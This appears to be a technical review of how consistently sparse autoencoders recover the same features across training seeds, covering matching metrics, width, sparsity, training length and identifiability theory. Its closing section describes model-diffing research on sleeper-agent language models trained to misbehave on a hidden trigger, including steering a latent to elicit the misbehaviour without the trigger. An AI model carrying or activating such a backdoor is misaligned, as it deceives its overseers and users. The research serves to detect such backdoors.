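An average near 0.80 therefore corresponded to a share of about two thirds, and also checking the encoder could only have lowered that share. The matches look sound. On Pythia-70M, the activations of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, while latents had almost no correlation with their second-best matches.

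Still, the choice of score doesn't explain the whole gap between the two studies. On the same Pythia model, the average matched cosine was below 0.72 in Paulo and Belrose's runs and 0.82 in Song and colleagues' runs. Song and colleagues used SAEs that are half as wide and reconstruct the residual stream instead of an MLP's output.

Song and colleagues also chose their settings to maximise agreement. For TopK, they tried six values of $k$ from 20 to 640 and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC, which was 20 on Pythia and 80 on Gemma. This is reasonable for showing how much agreement is achievable, but 0.80 is a poor estimate of the agreement to expect from an SAE whose developer chose $k$ for another reason.

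### What the unmatched latents represent

Many latents that appear in only one run still have good explanations. The average explanation score in Paulo and Belrose's runs was 0.72, where guessing would score 0.5. Latents found in more runs tended to score higher, but one latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations scored 0.865 even though its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. Another, for definite articles and similar words in legal language, scored 0.91, and its partner had a cosine similarity of 0.27. A single run probably misses a fair number of interpretable features.

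However, a good explanation isn't strong evidence that the language model learned the feature. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their autoencoder training on a GPT-2 with random weights. Explanations could still score highly, but the share of stable latents fell sharply and most latents became unstable, across a wide range of cosine thresholds. One likely reason for the high scores is that even a random network gives different tokens different activation vectors, so a latent can fire on a recognisable set of tokens.

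In the trained GPT-2, unstable latents mostly respond to spelling. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of explanations for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable latents, while "phrase" appears in 4.1% of explanations for unstable latents and 32.0% of those for stable ones. A typical unstable latent fires on words starting with "Tro", and a typical stable one fires on the phrase "no longer". Given 100 labelled explanations as examples, GPT-5 sorted another 100 into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

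Unstable latents also contribute little to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues set random groups of latents to zero and measured the change in explained variance and in GPT-2's next-token loss. Unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so the researchers zeroed four unstable latents for every stable one. By these averages, the unstable group fired about 1.6 times as often in total, yet zeroing it worsened both measures much less.

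This makes seed dependence less worrying for anyone who mainly wants an SAE to reconstruct activations well. But the averages cover random groups and ordinary text, so they are less reassuring for someone studying a particular latent, which could be unstable and still matter for a specific behaviour.

### Width

Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as the dictionary gets wider. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* reports the same trend for SAEs on Google's Gemini Embedding 2, which turns a whole text into a single vector. For each of three widths, the paper compares two SAEs trained with different seeds and counts one-to-one matches with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. The last column below is calculated from $k$, the width and the 2.048 billion vectors each SAE processed in training.

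| Width | $k$ | Matched latents | Share matched | Average firings per latent in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% | 128 million |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% | 16 million |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% | 4 million |

The widest SAE has a smaller share of matched latents than the narrowest, but 38 times as many of them. It also has far more latents that didn't recur across runs. Someone who wants a large set of reproducible features may still be better off with a wide dictionary.

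It is also unclear how much of the fall is due to width itself. All the SAEs trained for the same number of steps, so the average latent in the widest one fired 1/32 as often during training as in the narrowest. Since agreement usually rises with training, the wide SAEs may have needed more of it. The same concern applies to Paulo and Belrose's comparison, which used 8 billion training tokens at every width.

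Gerasimov and colleagues found a less consistent pattern when they compared widths of 16,384 and 65,536 in three layers each of GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. The stable share was lower at the larger width in seven of the nine layers, but the unstable share was higher in only five. At layer 4 of Pythia, the wider SAEs agreed better, with the stable share rising from 42% to 63% and the unstable share falling from 14% to 5%. At layer 7 of the same model, the unstable share rose from 6% to 47%. A change that large in a single layer may reflect a problem with those training runs, such as many dead latents, more than a general effect of width.

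Their nearest-neighbour rule may also favour wide dictionaries, because each latent has more candidates and several latents can be matched to the same partner. Small differences in these results deserve little weight. For GPT-2's layer 7 at width 16,384, 52% of latents were stable in one of their comparisons and 45% in another, perhaps because $k$ or the number of runs differed.

### Sparsity and the type of SAE

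Results are more consistent for $k$, the number of active latents in a TopK SAE. SAEs with a larger $k$ are usually less reproducible. Paulo and Belrose found this on Pythia-160M, and Gerasimov and colleagues found it on GPT-2, where raising $k$ from 32 to 80 lowered the share of stable latents from 62% to 50%. On Pythia-70M, Lim and colleagues found stable shares of 64% at $k = 64$, 56% at 128 and 3% at 256.

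The last figure comes from an extreme setting, since 256 active latents is half the number of dimensions in the activation vector. About 69% of the latents were dead, but this explains only part of the collapse, because only about 16% of the live latents were stable.

More sparsity doesn't always help. On Gemma, Song and colleagues got their best TopK score at $k = 80$, although they also tried the sparser settings of 20 and 40. Their synthetic experiments suggest a reason. When the data had exactly eight active features per input, recovery of the true directions peaked at $k = 8$ and fell off faster below that value than above it. On Pythia, the score was best at $k = 20$, the lowest value they tried, so the true peak may be lower.

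Studies disagree more sharply about whether TopK or an L1 penalty gives more reproducible features. Gerasimov and colleagues compared five types of SAE on GPT-2's layer 7, all with 16,384 latents:

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
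| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

(HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of $k$.)

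With about 60 active latents, the ReLU SAE is far more reproducible than the TopK SAE but reconstructs worse. The difference in reproducibility is smaller when the two are matched on reconstruction instead. The ReLU SAE with 91 active latents and the TopK SAE with 32 explain about the same variance, but 76% of the ReLU SAE's latents are stable, compared with 62% of the TopK SAE's. JumpReLU looks like a good compromise here, since with 93 active latents it reconstructs as well as TopK with 80 and has a third as many unstable latents.

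Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap on GPT-2 with an L1 penalty, both for ReLU SAEs and for Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. They note that earlier work with narrower ReLU SAEs had found more than 90% of latents shared between GPT-2 runs.

The PW-MCC scores from Song and colleagues reverse this ranking:

| SAE type | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
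| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Dead latents are a plausible cause. On Pythia, the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had many more dead or nearly dead latents than the TopK and Gated ones, and PW-MCC averages over all of them. A latent that never fires is unlikely to end up in the same direction in two runs. If 45% of the ReLU SAE's latents were dead and matched only at the chance level of about 0.14, a score of 0.47 would mean the rest averaged about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues added a loss term that revives dead latents, which could explain why their ReLU SAEs did so much better.

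Reporting PW-MCC for live latents alone would test this explanation. Until then, the safest conclusion is that ReLU SAEs can be very reproducible on GPT-2 and the ranking depends on the language model and the training recipe. In a single study, JumpReLU's score rises from 0.49 on one model to 0.74 on the other.

### Training length and layer

SAEs can look much less reproducible after short training runs than they would after longer ones. Lim and colleagues labeled latents that matched in both other runs or in neither. Of these, 15% matched in both after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. Song and colleagues also saw PW-MCC rise throughout training, and their BatchTopK SAEs were still improving at the end.

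More training doesn't remove all the disagreement. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell quickly at first, then levelled off near 8%, not far below the 10% at a billion tokens. The stable share kept rising, but more slowly, so the extra training mostly stabilised latents that already recurred in some runs.

Training length may also explain the largest conflict in this literature. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* and Lim and colleagues both trained TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The first study found an average best-match cosine of at most 0.32, with fewer than 10% of latents above 0.7. The second found an average of 0.79, with 64% of latents above 0.7. The SAEs in the first study are twice as wide, but no other comparison shows width having so large an effect, and both figures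 use decoder directions alone. An average of 0.32 isn't far above the 0.19 expected from random directions, as one would expect if training had stopped too early. Differences in data order or learning rate may also have contributed.

There is less evidence on how agreement varies by layer. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable features fell from 22% at layer 4 to 8% at layer 7 and 3% at layer 10. It also fell with depth in Gemma, but not consistently in Pythia. Paulo and Belrose found nearly constant agreement across Pythia's middle layers and lower agreement in the early layers and the last one. Both results suggest caution about SAEs for early layers. Agreement also depends on which part of the layer the SAE is trained on, but the direction varies by model. SAEs on MLP outputs agreed more than SAEs on the residual stream in GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small language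 model, but not in Pythia.

### Firing frequency

Latents that fire often are more reproducible on average. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, the mean matched cosine rose from 0.51 in the group of rarest latents to 0.96 in the group of most frequent ones. But these two groups contain only 127 and 33 latents. The three middle groups contain about 16,100 in total and have means of 0.74, 0.84 and 0.89, with a wide spread within each.

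That spread helps explain why firing frequency poorly predicts whether an individual latent is stable. Lim and colleagues tested how well frequency alone separates stable latents from unstable ones. The AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.61 on Pythia-70M and 0.49 on GPT-2. They had first excluded latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, which removes many of the easiest cases. Paulo and Belrose found that the relationship isn't monotonic. The rarest latents usually had no counterpart, but a significant number of unmatched latents fired more often than those with counterparts in every run.

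*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* found a much stronger link, with scores between 0.80 and 0.92 for the wider SAEs. But it predicted whether a latent has a match in every larger SAE, not in an SAE trained with another seed, and it counted only activations above the SAE's median. Latents that often fire strongly may be more reproducible than those that often fire weakly, in which case counting all firings would miss much of the signal.

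### Checking a quoted figure

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that often fewer than 50% of features remain the same across seeds. Readers need to know the model, the width and the matching rule to tell whether this applies to a particular SAE. A pairwise count on the 96 GPT-2 dictionaries would contradict it, while the Llama dictionaries would support it.

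The share of features that match across runs depends on the cosine threshold, whether the encoder also had to match, and how many other runs had to contain the feature. An average cosine is easier to interpret when the chance level is known. *PhysSAE* describes a mean matched cosine of about 0.35 as low consistency for its physics networks. That would be only slightly above chance in a space with 128 dimensions, but well above it in one with thousands.

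The shared fraction can depend as much on the number of live latents as on the matching threshold. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, penalising large weights raised the strictly shared fraction of live latents from under 2% to about 35%. But at $k = 40$ the penalty also cut the number of live latents from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared features therefore rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600, a much smaller relative increase than that in the shared fraction.

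Runs can also agree because they started from the same weights. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) retrained SAEs for PaliGemma 2, an image-text model, with a new seed and a new data order. Latents with the same index had a mean cosine of 0.93, and more than 99.5% of latents found their best match at their own index. The two runs almost certainly began from the same weights, so the 0.93 shows that further training preserved a dictionary. It is weak evidence about whether two independently initialized runs would find the same one.

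Runs with different starting weights often share their data order, as in the experiments by Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues. Sharing the order isolates the effect of the seed, but Lim and colleagues point out that it probably makes the runs easier to match. Retraining an SAE on reshuffled data will probably give somewhat lower agreement than these studies found.

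If the figure is meant to support a claim about interventions, Li recommends reporting both how many matched pairs pass an ablation test and how many reach a high decoder cosine.

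## Why differences remain after the order is removed

Matching removes differences in order, but many latents still have no close counterpart in the other run. Some of these mismatches come from unfinished training. The rest would remain even after perfect training if the data allow several equally good dictionaries that aren't reorderings of one another.

### Three directions on a circle

Suppose the activation vectors cover a circle of radius 1 evenly. A TopK SAE has $k = 1$ and three latents, with decoder directions at 0°, 120° and 240° and encoder rows equal to those directions. Each latent fires on the third of the circle nearest to its direction. An input at an angle $\varphi$ from that direction has a squared reconstruction error of $\sin^2\varphi$, so the average error is

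$$\frac{3}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/3}^{\pi/3}\sin^2\varphi\,d\varphi = \frac12 - \frac{3\sqrt3}{8\pi} \approx 0.29 .$$

With one latent active at a time, three directions can't do better than this, because equal spacing minimises the average error.

Turning all three directions by 60° puts them at 60°, 180° and 300°. The average error is still 0.29, because the circle is unchanged by rotation. But each old direction has a cosine of 0.5 with two of the new ones and −1 with the third, so even the best permutation gives three cosines of 0.5. The latents also respond to different inputs. The old latent at 0° shares half its inputs with the new one at 60° and the other half with the new one at 300°.

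A rotation by any other angle also leaves the error at 0.29, so a continuous range of dictionaries is equally good. The random starting weights determine which one training reaches. More data and longer training wouldn't make two runs agree.

PW-MCC would not detect this difference because it takes absolute values. It would pair each direction with its opposite and give a score of 1, even though the latents at 0° and 180° never fire on the same input.

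The ambiguity comes from the data. If the activation vectors pointed only at 0°, 120° and 240°, the first dictionary would reconstruct them perfectly, while the turned one would have an error of 0.75 on every input.

### When the data determine the dictionary

Mathematicians studied this problem before anyone trained SAEs on language models. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, assume that every data vector is $x = Aa$, where the dictionary $A$ has $M$ columns and the code $a$ has at most $k$ nonzero entries. They also assume the spark condition, under which no two different $k$-sparse codes give the same vector. Equivalently, any $2k$ columns of $A$ are linearly independent, because if two codes gave the same vector, their difference would combine at most $2k$ columns into zero.

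Their theorem says that if the data contain enough varied codes, the dictionary is unique up to order and scale. Any other dictionary $B$ with $M$ columns that reproduces the data exactly, also with at most $k$ active entries per input, must be $A$ with its columns reordered and rescaled. (The scale factors can be negative, so this includes changes of sign.)

The argument is short for $k = 1$, where each input is a multiple of one column of $A$ and must also be a multiple of one column of $B$. Inputs from different columns of $A$ can't be multiples of the same column of $B$, because those columns of $A$ would then be parallel, which the spark condition forbids. So each column of $A$ is parallel to a different column of $B$.

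For larger $k$, the proof first matches subspaces. The inputs that use a given set of $k$ columns of $A$ fill a $k$-dimensional subspace. $B$ has only finitely many sets of $k$ columns, so with enough of these inputs, at least $k$ independent ones must use the same set in $B$. That set then spans the same subspace. The proof then uses a lemma to match the columns themselves. Intuitively, columns lie where subspaces intersect. For example, if columns 1 and 2 span one plane and columns 1 and 3 span another, the planes meet only along column 1.

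The dictionary in the circle example satisfies the spark condition for $k = 1$, since no two of its directions are parallel. But the theorem doesn't apply, because most points on the circle aren't multiples of any of the three directions. With two active latents, zero error becomes possible, but the spark condition then requires four linearly independent directions, and a plane has at most two.

### How real SAEs compare with the premises

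Song and colleagues use this theorem to explain why TopK SAEs can learn consistent features. TopK enforces sparsity, training pushes the reconstruction error towards zero, and they argue that training also leads to the spark condition.

TopK constrains only the code, though, so it doesn't guarantee that the data satisfy the sparsity premise. It keeps $k$ latents on every input whether or not the activation vector is really a sum of $k$ features. The reconstruction error isn't zero either. The 96 GPT-2 dictionaries that Gerasimov and colleagues compared left about 11% of the variance unexplained.

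The sample requirement is the condition furthest from being met in practice. Hillar and Sommer's main theorem uses $k\binom{M}{k}^2$ vectors, and even their versions that need fewer require several from each possible set of active latents. With 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, there are about $10^{180}$ such sets, but each GPT-2 SAE was trained on a billion tokens.

The spark condition is the easiest premise to satisfy. Almost any dictionary meets it if $2k$ is no larger than the number of dimensions. Here $2k$ is 128, and GPT-2 has 768 dimensions. But Song and colleagues' proof that training produces the spark condition doesn't work for ordinary SAEs. The proof relies on what they call the round-trip property, which requires that decoding any $k$-sparse code and encoding the result returns the same code. This property implies the spark condition because if two $k$-sparse codes decoded to the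 same vector, the encoder could return only one of them.

The trouble is that a linear encoder followed by TopK can't have this property when $k \ge 2$ and there are more latents than dimensions. Take a code whose only nonzero entries are $f_i$ and $f_j$. With encoder row $w_i$ and decoder directions $a_i$ and $a_j$, the encoder computes entry $i$ as

$$w_i \cdot (f_i a_i + f_j a_j) = f_i\,(w_i \cdot a_i) + f_j\,(w_i \cdot a_j),$$

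plus any bias. For this to equal $f_i$ whatever the values of $f_i$ and $f_j$, $w_i \cdot a_i$ must be 1 and $w_i \cdot a_j$ must be 0. If that held for every pair, the encoder matrix times the decoder matrix would be an $M \times M$ identity matrix. That is impossible, because the product's rank can't exceed the number of dimensions.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) later relaxed some of these premises in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*. They allow for noise and show that some or all of the true directions can be recoverable even when the spark condition fails, the assumed width is too large, or the data contain far fewer sets of active features than the original theorem requires. The original theorem can't guarantee agreement because SAEs don't meet all its premises, but that doesn't prove that SAE features are arbitrary.

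Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond*, analyse the SAE's own loss. They prove that its minimum recovers the true features if the SAE is wide enough, its activation rule is sparse, and the features are so rare that almost every nonzero input contains only one. (They call the solution unique, which has to mean unique up to order.)

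They also argue that such extreme rarity is necessary, but their counterexample doesn't establish this for ReLU. It has three features with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. The first two are active with strength 1, so the input is $(1, 1)$. The pre-activations are 1, 1 and −1, and ReLU sets the −1 to 0, which gives the correct code. Recovery fails in this example only if the SAE can keep just one latent.

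### A test with known features

Song and colleagues' synthetic test with 16 directions in 8 dimensions comes much closer to meeting the theory's premises. They generated 50,000 inputs, each combining three of the 16 directions with Gaussian coefficients, which allows 560 possible choices of directions. One of Hillar and Sommer's random-sampling results implies that 50,000 samples are enough for a unique answer with a probability of about 95%, although that result is for coefficients drawn from a different distribution.

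TopK SAEs with the right width and $k$ recovered the true directions almost perfectly, scoring 0.97, while standard ReLU SAEs scored 0.63, barely above chance. Agreement between runs levelled off at similar values.

The TopK result supports the theory. The ReLU result is harder to interpret because half of the Gaussian coefficients are negative, and ReLU activations can't be negative. A ReLU SAE needs two latents for a direction that occurs with both signs, so 16 latents are too few for 16 directions. The TopK encoder in Song and colleagues' proof allows negative activations. If the encoder in their experiment did too, the comparison favored TopK.

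On synthetic data with signed codes, Nelson and colleagues' ordinary TopK SAEs, which allow only positive activations, reached a mean matched cosine of 0.61 between runs. Switching to AbsTopK, which allows both signs, raised it to 0.94. The 0.63 is therefore poor evidence that an L1 penalty makes features less reproducible, especially since ReLU SAEs with that penalty had the largest share of stable latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2.

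Agreement also falls when the dictionary is too narrow. In another of Song and colleagues' tests, SAEs with 80 latents had to represent 800 true directions in 20 dimensions. They scored 0.74 against the true directions, compared with about 0.67 expected by chance, and 0.62 against each other. An SAE this narrow has to leave most features out or blend them together, and runs can differ in how they do this. Real SAEs may face the same problem, since nobody knows how many features a language model has.

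### One dictionary, several codes

Two runs could learn exactly the same dictionary and still disagree about which latents are active. Take four directions in a plane:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = (0, 1), \quad d_3 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}(2, 1), \quad d_4 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}(1, 2).$$

The codes $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 0.745, 0.745)$ both reconstruct the input $(1, 1)$ exactly with two active latents, but they have no active latent in common. An L1 penalty would be lower for the second code, whose entries have a smaller sum. The TopK loss is the same for both because it measures only reconstruction.

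Nelson and colleagues prove a formal version of this idea. They construct a dictionary for which every $k$-sparse encoder has an alternative that gives the same reconstructions. If some inputs use the ambiguous directions, the two encoders activate different latents on at least some of them, so even a perfectly stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes.

The theorem doesn't show how often this happens in practice. The constructed dictionary is unusually redundant because all its directions lie in $k$ dimensions. The rival encoder can also be any continuous function, including ones that a linear encoder followed by TopK couldn't compute.

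The codes of real SAEs do agree less than their dictionaries suggest. Nelson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents and $k = 40$ on Pythia-160M. The mean matched cosine between runs was 0.81, but after matching, the overlap between the two sets of active latents (the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either) was only 0.40. The runs therefore shared about 23 of their 40 active latents on a typical token. Some of the disagreement must come from latents with no real counterpart, so the 0.40 doesn't isolate the effect in the theorem.

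Weak encoders don't seem to be the main cause of the remaining differences. Nelson and colleagues kept the learned dictionaries but computed the codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard algorithm that picks directions one at a time, and the overlap fell to 0.35.

### Near-uniqueness with imperfect reconstruction

The spark condition either holds or fails, but when reconstruction is imperfect, we also need to know how close the directions are to being linearly dependent. For example, two directions 1° apart are linearly independent, so they can satisfy the condition for $k = 1$, but a tiny error is enough to make one look like the other.

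The restricted isometry property, a condition from signal processing, measures this. It requires every sufficiently sparse code $z$ to satisfy

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2 ,$$

so that decoding roughly preserves length. For two unit directions with cosine $c$, the smallest possible $\delta$ is $|c|$. For the four directions in the plane, some nonzero code decodes to zero, so no $\delta$ below 1 works.

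Checking the property for every possible set of latents is impractical, so Nelson and colleagues use an approximate version. It requires the inequality to hold only for codes on a set $S$ that combines the latents active on two random inputs. They estimate a dictionary's violation as the average squared distance from 1 of the eigenvalues of $D_S^\top D_S$, where $D_S$ contains the directions in $S$. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, this average would be about 0.10. The TopK SAEs scored 0.18 on Pythia and 0.16 on DINOv2, so the directions in these sets overlap more than random ones would.

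They then prove that two SAEs must nearly agree if both satisfy this condition with $\delta < 1$ and have a small enough reconstruction error on essentially every input. A single signed permutation approximately aligns both the dictionaries and the codes, and the remaining differences shrink to zero along with the reconstruction error. The proof resembles Hillar and Sommer's. It matches subspaces between the runs, then finds each latent where two subspaces intersect.

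That last step requires every latent to occur in two sets of active latents that share no other latent. Hierarchical features can violate this requirement. If a "lion" latent fires only when a "starts with L" latent also fires, any two sets containing the "lion" latent also share the "starts with L" latent, so their intersection can't isolate the "lion" direction.

The theorem is also far from applying to real SAEs numerically. It requires the length of the reconstruction error to be at most

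$$\frac{\zeta\,(1-\delta)\,\alpha}{8\sqrt{k}\,(\alpha+2)}, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{1-\Big(\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\Big)^2},$$

where $\zeta$ measures how varied the codes are within one set of active latents. For inputs of length 1 and $k = 40$, even the most favourable values of $\delta$ and $\zeta$ give a limit of about 1/150. The TopK SAEs on Pythia had a mean squared error of 0.166, which corresponds to an error of length 0.4, about 60 times the limit. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing what affects agreement than for guaranteeing it.

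Nelson and colleagues found a gap in their original proof while formalising it in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Their assumption about varied codes was too weak, because the varied examples also have to share a set of active latents in the second SAE. They fixed this by assuming that the codes within each set fill a region of positive volume. Lean has checked the matching argument and the final bounds. The step that derives the shared examples from the new assumption has only a written proof.

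### Unstable latents in shared subspaces

If two runs represent the same region of activation space with different directions, as on the circle, their unmatched latents should span similar subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this among the unstable latents of their GPT-2 SAEs.

Effective rank estimates how many dimensions a group of directions fills. In groups of equal size, it was about 500 for unstable latents and about 620 for stable ones, out of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. The leading directions among one run's unstable latents also approximated another run's unstable latents nearly as well as they approximated those of the original run.

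That overlap is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a subspace with 500 of 768 dimensions contains, on average, 65% of the squared length of a random direction. The leading directions could also coincide for any choice of latents, because GPT-2's activation vectors vary most along them.

In a second test, more specific to unstable latents, Gerasimov and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise these latents from their decoder directions alone, then applied it to a different run. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was almost the same in both runs and levelled off at about 0.7. A classifier that always answered "unstable" would score only about 0.2 when a tenth of the latents are unstable. So unstable latents tend to occupy a recognisable region that recurs across seeds, although the individual directions within it don't recur.

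To test whether low rank alone can cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic dataset with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Each input was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 general features in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The subspaces these latents spanned were still much more similar across runs than random subspaces.

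If the usual threshold of 0.7 applied here, the 25% match rate is too low to come from rotation within a plane. A threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46°, and with three evenly spaced latents the nearest partner is never more than 60° away, so they would match those of a randomly turned copy about 76% of the time. Twenty latents would almost always match. The learned latents probably pointed partly out of the plane, perhaps because they mixed in other features. The experiment shows that features in a low-rank group can be unstable, but the choice of basis alone doesn't fully explain the result.

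The data also still contained information about the 20 features. Gerasimov and colleagues took inputs on which exactly one unstable latent was active, added the reconstruction error back to that latent's contribution, and clustered the results. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the SAE's own directions were. This method isn't a practical repair, since it requires knowing how many features to look for, and putting the improved directions back into the SAE and retraining the encoder didn't improve reconstruction. But the result means that in this case the SAEs failed to find an answer that the data at least partly determined.

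Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that the low-rank mechanism produces every unstable latent in a real model. But their SAEs for a randomly initialised GPT-2 were unstable, which fits the broader theory because the activations of an untrained network probably have less of the sparse structure that determines a dictionary.

### Splitting and composition

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* calls a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature divides into smaller ones). The paper tests completeness by inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, using eight GPT-2 SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 latents. Latents whose decoder cosine similarity was below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed information. Latents with a similarity above 0.7 to at least one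 latent tended to make reconstruction worse, because the combined SAE represented the same information twice.

Some of the larger SAE's latents were close to several latents in the smaller one, which suggests that larger SAEs also combine features. Suppose the data contain three colours and three shapes. An SAE can represent them with six latents, with two active on each input. With nine latents, it can give each combination, such as "blue square", its own latent. Only one latent is then active on each input, which is sparser, but each latent is less atomic because it combines a colour and a shape.

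The paper looked for such combinations by training further SAEs on the decoder directions of an existing one. A latent for "Einstein" broke down into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

These experiments vary the width, not the seed, but the same choice between combined and separate features can make two runs of equal width differ. For example, an SAE with 15 latents might be trained on two separate families, each with three colours and three shapes. It can use nine latents for the colour-shape combinations of the first family and six for the individual colours and shapes of the second, or the reverse. If the families are equally common, both dictionaries score equally well but share no latents.

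The usual threshold would hide most of this difference. If the features are orthogonal and equally strong, "blue square" has a cosine of $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$ with "blue", which is above the threshold, so one-to-one matching would count 12 of the 15 latents as shared.

Splitting can occur even in an optimal dictionary. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives properties that any optimal dictionary must have when codes are nonnegative and carry an L1 penalty, without assuming how the data were generated. Splitting and absorption follow from how the penalty interacts with the data. The paper also finds that larger SAEs can stop splitting once the dictionary groups the data along separate rays from the origin. On the circle, where every point is on its own ray, adding another direction would always reduce the error.

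### Curved concepts and local optima

Circles also occur in language models. Earlier work cited in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* found a cluster of GPT-2 latents whose reconstructions of weekday names form a cycle. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that a concept with several dimensions can have several valid SAE bases. If so, we should expect different seeds to divide it differently. This is probably less of a problem for weekdays than for continuous quantities, since an SAE can give each of the seven days its own latent.

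Two runs may also differ because at least one stopped at a local optimum, a solution that small changes can't improve but that isn't the best available. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation accounts for most of the remaining disagreement between their improved SAEs. Their main evidence is that a more expressive encoder reduced reconstruction error on Pythia but made the runs agree less. They acknowledge that their SAEs may instead be too small to represent the data.

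The final loss can sometimes separate these explanations. If one of the three latents on the circle dies, the other two minimize the error by pointing in opposite directions, and the average error rises from 0.29 to 0.50. Turning the dictionary does not change the error. Equal losses are less informative, because a complicated loss function can have many separate local optima with nearly the same loss. One could also move gradually from one matched dictionary to the other and measure the loss along the way. On the circle it would stay constant, whereas a rise in between would suggest separate optima.

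No single explanation covers all the evidence. Basis choice and splitting best explain disagreement that persists after long training, such as the roughly 8% of GPT-2 latents that remained unstable after 10 billion tokens. Poor optimisation or too little training is more likely to be the cause when many latents are dead or agreement is still rising.

### Telling the causes apart

The table lists what each cause would typically look like when two SAEs have the same width and the same training data.

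| Cause | Reconstruction error | Matched decoder cosines | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different order only | Identical | All equal to 1 | The codes are identical after reordering |
| Same directions, different codes | Nearly equal | High | The sets of active latents overlap little after matching |
| Different basis for the same subspace | Nearly equal | Low or moderate for a group of latents | The group in one run approximates the group in the other better than random groups do |
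| Splitting or composition | Often nearly equal | Moderate, with several plausible partners | The partners divide up the original latent's inputs, or are active together on them |
| Feature missing from one run | Equal or higher in that run | Low for that latent | Adding the latent to the other SAE improves its reconstruction |
| Failed or unfinished training | Higher in one run, or still falling in both | Low for many latents | Many latents are dead, or agreement rises with more training |

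The subspace check needs the most care because a large group of unstable latents can span the whole space, so any latent from another run would appear to fit. In a 16,384-wide GPT-2 dictionary, about 10% of the latents are unstable, which is roughly 1,600 directions in a space of 768 dimensions. Comparing small groups of related latents, or only the leading directions of a large group, avoids this problem. The random groups used for comparison should contain the same number of latents and come from the same trained dictionaries, because trained directions overlap more than uniformly random ones.

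## Training a dictionary with a fixed order

Two runs number their latents differently because both the loss and the random starting weights treat every position alike. Starting every run from the same weights can make the numbers comparable, as can changing the loss so that it treats each position differently. A shared order is useful only if the runs also learn the same features.

### Starting from the same weights

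In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use shared starting weights to find out what fine-tuning changes inside a language model. They tested sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears in the prompt. They trained one SAE with about 256,000 latents on the original model, then fine-tuned it further along two paths. One path introduced the sleeper agent's training data first and then the sleeper agent itself, and the other reversed the order. Every copy kept the original numbering, so they could compare latent $i$ before and after each step without matching.

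They then looked for latents that had rotated to a cosine similarity below 0.7 in the second step of both paths, and found 169. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample, and steering with one latent they identified made the model misbehave without its trigger. But when they repeated this with an ordinary model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude still flagged 17%. Researchers can therefore find latents that changed by comparing them by index, but they need further tests to show which changes matter.

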